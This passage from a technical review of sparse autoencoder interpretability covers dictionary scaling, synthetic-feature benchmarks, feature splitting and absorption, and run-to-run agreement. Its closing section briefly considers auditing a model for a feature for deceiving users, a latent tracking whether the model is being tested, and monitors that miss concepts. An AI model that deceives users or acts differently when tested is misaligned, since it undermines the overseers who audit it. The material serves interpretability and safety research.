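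Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other, which they took to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and put it on the harmless side of the condition. Either way, the slopes may not be a good guide, since latents need not match features one to one.

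The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of only about 0.05, and an SAE could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if the feature could be stronger or weaker, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, because the SAE learned a set of axes instead of dividing up the surface. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

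Latents crowding onto manifolds could also explain the frequency threshold in Sonnet, which looks like evidence for discrete features. Under this model, crowding would make the frequency of the rarest feature found proportional to *N*<sup>−(1+β)</sup>. With β at 0.05, that is almost impossible to distinguish from the 1/*N* pattern the Anthropic team observed.

Evidence from real dictionaries mostly suggests that crowding is limited. Latents packed onto a small manifold should point in almost the same direction as their neighbors, but Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. In the one SAE they examined closely, the near-duplicates were dead. Delisle and Tan found crowding around the dominant direction in their ten models, but it involved only 38 to 106 latents per dictionary, or about 1% of those alive. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary did not increase that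 number.

Shi and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction that barely affected the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used only two latents for that direction. The waste came from the first SAE's training objective, so a larger dictionary would not have fixed it.

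### Tests on data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, so a shortage of latents could not explain a failure.

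They compared four designs:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each token.
- BatchTopK fixes the average number across a batch of tokens, so it can use more latents on some tokens than on others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka has to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, then from successively larger parts, which encourages it to put general features first.

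In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. Rarity therefore explains much of TopK's shortfall but not the failure of the other three, which had the same data and number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions that reconstruct the data equally well.

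However, the data are unusually crowded, with many features for the number of dimensions. By the compressed-sensing formula, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions even if the unknown constant is as low as 1. Real models may have more dimensions relative to their features. TopK succeeded, so the directions were learnable, but the other designs might do better on less crowded data.

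In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". The researchers estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They scored how well each latent detects its best-matching feature using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

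The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but matched the features less well.

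Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, since the features in their data really are directions. But their SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, and they acknowledge that training favors mixing several features in one latent when the dictionary is narrow. The small dictionary size could therefore explain part of the shortfall, so this is weaker evidence against scaling than the test by Korznikov and colleagues. The benchmark also barely tests very rare features, because its rarest feature is set to occur about once in 2,000 samples.

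The two teams disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came closest to the true directions and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used different settings and measures, and did not test plain TopK.

On real models, Matryoshka SAEs have at least one clear advantage, lower absorption. Shi and colleagues report that the design reduced absorption on a first-letter task in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. In SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, absorption increased with dictionary width in the other designs.

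### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also questioned whether standard tests can show that an SAE has found a real model's features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, then trained restricted versions. One version had a frozen decoder, so its latents kept their random starting directions. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined what each latent responded to. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

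The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment or programming language. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
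| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 to almost any feature, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction. The latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature even though, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, its starting direction has essentially no chance of being within the permitted range of that feature. The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison,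 though one half of each still learns.

Training also makes more difference than the similar averages suggest. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Trained SAEs also reconstruct better outside language models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data. In one dataset, trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while a frozen-decoder version left 22%.

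TopK's strong results on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored nearly as well as the fully trained one on the standard tests. The tests on artificial data show that better design can matter as much as dictionary size, but they have not yet led to a design that reliably finds more of a real model's features.

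## The view that there is no fixed list of features to complete

The views above assume that a model has a definite set of features, whether or not SAEs can find them all. Some researchers doubt this, because the features an SAE appears to find depend on the size of its dictionary, its training data and chance.

### Feature splitting

The 1M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found that it split into two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary.

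The earthquake latents, which had no counterpart in the 1M dictionary, look like features it missed. But the eleven San Francisco latents could be either separate features that the 1M dictionary had merged or parts of one feature that a larger dictionary would divide further. If there is no natural place to stop dividing, the model has no definite number of features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues examined whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units can be broken into smaller ones.

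To separate new latents from finer versions of old ones, the researchers stitched dictionaries together by adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. They then measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now adding it twice. In that case, the researchers could replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary with the new ones.

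Testing every combination would have taken too much computing power, so they used cosine similarity instead. In GPT-2 small, they counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They turned a dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288 in stages by adding the new latents and swapping the others in groups, and the error fell on average at each step.

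Larger dictionaries find information that smaller ones miss. But which latents count as new depends partly on the cutoff the researchers choose, and they used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma 2 2B.

### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

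Suppose a dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with either six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, or nine latents, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, even though they contain no more information. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, representing a blue square with two latents gives a penalty of 2 under the loss that Anthropic used. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.4.

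To test whether real latents are combinations like this, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

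Given explanations of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. But they explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance could include something specific to Einstein that the meta-latents leave out.

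If borough latents are combinations too, the completeness test on Sonnet becomes harder to interpret. A larger dictionary might gain a Hackney latent by combining features a smaller dictionary already had, such as those for London and inner-city districts. Its score would rise even though it had found no new feature.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

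### Feature absorption

The same incentive produces the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, in which a math latent fails to fire on algebra. The sparsity penalty is higher when the math and algebra latents both fire than when only one does. The SAE can lower the penalty, with an equally good reconstruction, by including the math direction in the algebra latent's direction and keeping the math latent off.

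For example, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In each SAE for Google's gemini-embedding-2, they looked for a latent that detects the prefix "a". The table shows how often that latent fired on examples with each of four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
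|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases. A completeness test that used an "ah" word would count "a" as found in this dictionary, even though the "a" latent misses most examples with "ab", "ap" or "as". Some boroughs counted as found in the Sonnet test may also be only partly covered.

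The general latent returned in the largest dictionary, which also had more active latents per text (128, versus 32 in the two smaller ones). When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from forcing an SAE to use too few latents at once. If so, splitting reflects a flaw in how researchers train SAEs and is weak evidence about whether the model has a fixed list of features.

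### Continuous features

Feature manifolds would make features difficult to count even with a perfect SAE. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah considers a model that represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Every point on such a manifold has its own direction and fixed meaning. If each direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and none would be privileged over the others.

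The days of the week could count as one circular feature, two features for the axes of the circle's plane, seven for the named days, or infinitely many for the moments in the week. Olah thinks a set of one-dimensional features can probably always describe a manifold, but he leaves open whether any one set is the natural choice. He also thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, as long as features still add together and scaling a feature up still makes it stronger. His objection therefore applies to counting directions, and a list of whole manifolds could still be finite.

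Peng and colleagues suggest that manifolds may not need to be listed separately. They show that features with unrelated directions can produce a manifold simply because some of them tend to be active together. In their dictionaries, small sets of latents reproduced the manifolds for dates and for colors.

### Agreement between training runs

If a model has a fixed list of features and an SAE finds the most common ones, two SAEs of the same size should find nearly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful breakdown of activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

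Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that better training can make runs much more consistent, and reached a consistency score of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs. This score is not directly comparable to the 30%, because it is the average similarity between matched latents, while the 30% is the share of latents that pass a strict test.

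The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. A match counted as strict only if a latent had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity above 0.7 in each. The table gives the share of strict matches for Gemma 2 2B.

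| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Without the similarity requirement, agreement for BatchTopK was much higher, rising from 67% to 83%. But some of these looser pairs have little in common, such as a latent for medical topics matched with one for mathematical expressions, code and lists. Reconstruction quality did not indicate agreement either, since it came close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when most latents still had no strict match.

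The comparison uses a single reference run, so it does not show how closely two full-length runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, runs converge on the same features as the amount of data grows. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, which skeptics of a fixed list doubt.

Differences between runs might also matter less than they seem to. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or to predicting the model's output. These latents also fall within small groups of dimensions that do recur from run to run. Different runs may therefore cover the same parts of the activation space with different directions. Manifolds could produce this pattern, since two SAEs could divide the same circle into different arcs.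 If so, two SAEs could recover the same space that a model uses but give different counts of the features in it.

### Evidence for a fixed list

Peng and colleagues make the most direct case for a fixed list. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a finite set, that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that this set is unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly using fewer features at a time, and any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many.

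They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still find the most common ones. For a dictionary of *m* latents, the guarantee covers any feature *i* whose frequency *p<sub>i</sub>* satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the sum is the total frequency of all features after the *m*th most common, and *C* is a constant. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>, with α greater than 1, the number of features guaranteed grows as *m*<sup>1−1/α</sup>. With α at 2, making the dictionary 100 times larger would guarantee only 10 times as many features. Under Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues suggested for Sonnet, α is 1 and the guaranteed number does not grow at all. Simulated SAEs found far more features than the theorem promises, so the guarantee may be much too cautious.

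The theory predicts that latents in a small dictionary will reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, gave an overlap of at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

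Peng and colleagues think each of the San Francisco latents mixes a feature for the area with a feature for something more specific, such as Alcatraz, because Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong. With enough latents and a weaker penalty, the area and the landmark should get separate latents. Something similar happened in their own dictionaries, where the median similarity between the latents for two-letter prefixes fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072.

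These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries divide up activations arbitrarily. But they come from embedding models, and nobody has yet repeated the tests on the activations inside a model like Sonnet. The latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary represent very common features, so their stability does not show that there is a fixed list of rare features, which Olah thinks may be the vast majority.

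### Neurons as the units

Some researchers have returned to studying a language model's neurons, which already form a fixed list because the model's design sets how many there are. Neurons are units that each compute a single number, and they sit in layers between the steps where the model moves information from one token to another. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

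In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explaining a model's behavior takes no more neurons than it does SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B made a verb agree with its subject. They note that using neurons avoids reconstruction error, feature splitting and feature absorption, but they do not estimate how many features a model has.

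*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) questions starting with an assumed list of features and trying to extract them all. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and doubts that the question matters much.

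Neurons also show something like feature splitting. Cammarata found that a small image model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron could count as one feature, for the name, or as two, for the program and the Gospel's author.

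Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This is evidence against Olah's assumption that each coffee shop has its own feature.

None of these studies gives a total number of features. A list of neurons is complete by definition, but researchers would still need a complete account of what each neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. The list also doesn't apply directly to the Sonnet test, because that test used the residual stream, where the individual numbers have no special status.

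### Which uses need a complete list

How much an incomplete dictionary matters depends on what it is used for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs are best suited to finding things nobody had thought to look for.

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for discovery because researchers can check each finding separately. If a latent suggests that a model keeps track of whether it is being tested, they can check whether the latent fires on new examples and whether changing it alters the model's behavior. The result holds even if the dictionary lacks many other features, or if another training run would have divided the concept differently.

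A claim that a model lacks some feature depends on the features the dictionary missed. Suppose an auditor searches for a latent for deceiving users and finds none. If the auditor initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had such a feature, and the dictionary has latents for 60% of features of that kind, the failed search lowers the probability only to 29%. If the dictionary covers just 5% of them, the probability is still 49%. The auditor usually doesn't know the coverage, which could be especially low for behavior that rarely appears in the training text.

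Claims that researchers have removed a concept face the same difficulty. If an algebra latent had absorbed the math direction, switching off the math latent would leave much of the model's representation of algebra intact. A monitor that relies on the math latent would also miss passages about algebra.

When researchers know the concept in advance, they can look for it without a dictionary. They can collect examples with and without the concept and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them using the model's activations. A probe can succeed even if no latent matches the concept, so a failed probe is better evidence that the feature is absent than a missing latent is. The result still applies only to the layer tested and to information the probe can detect.
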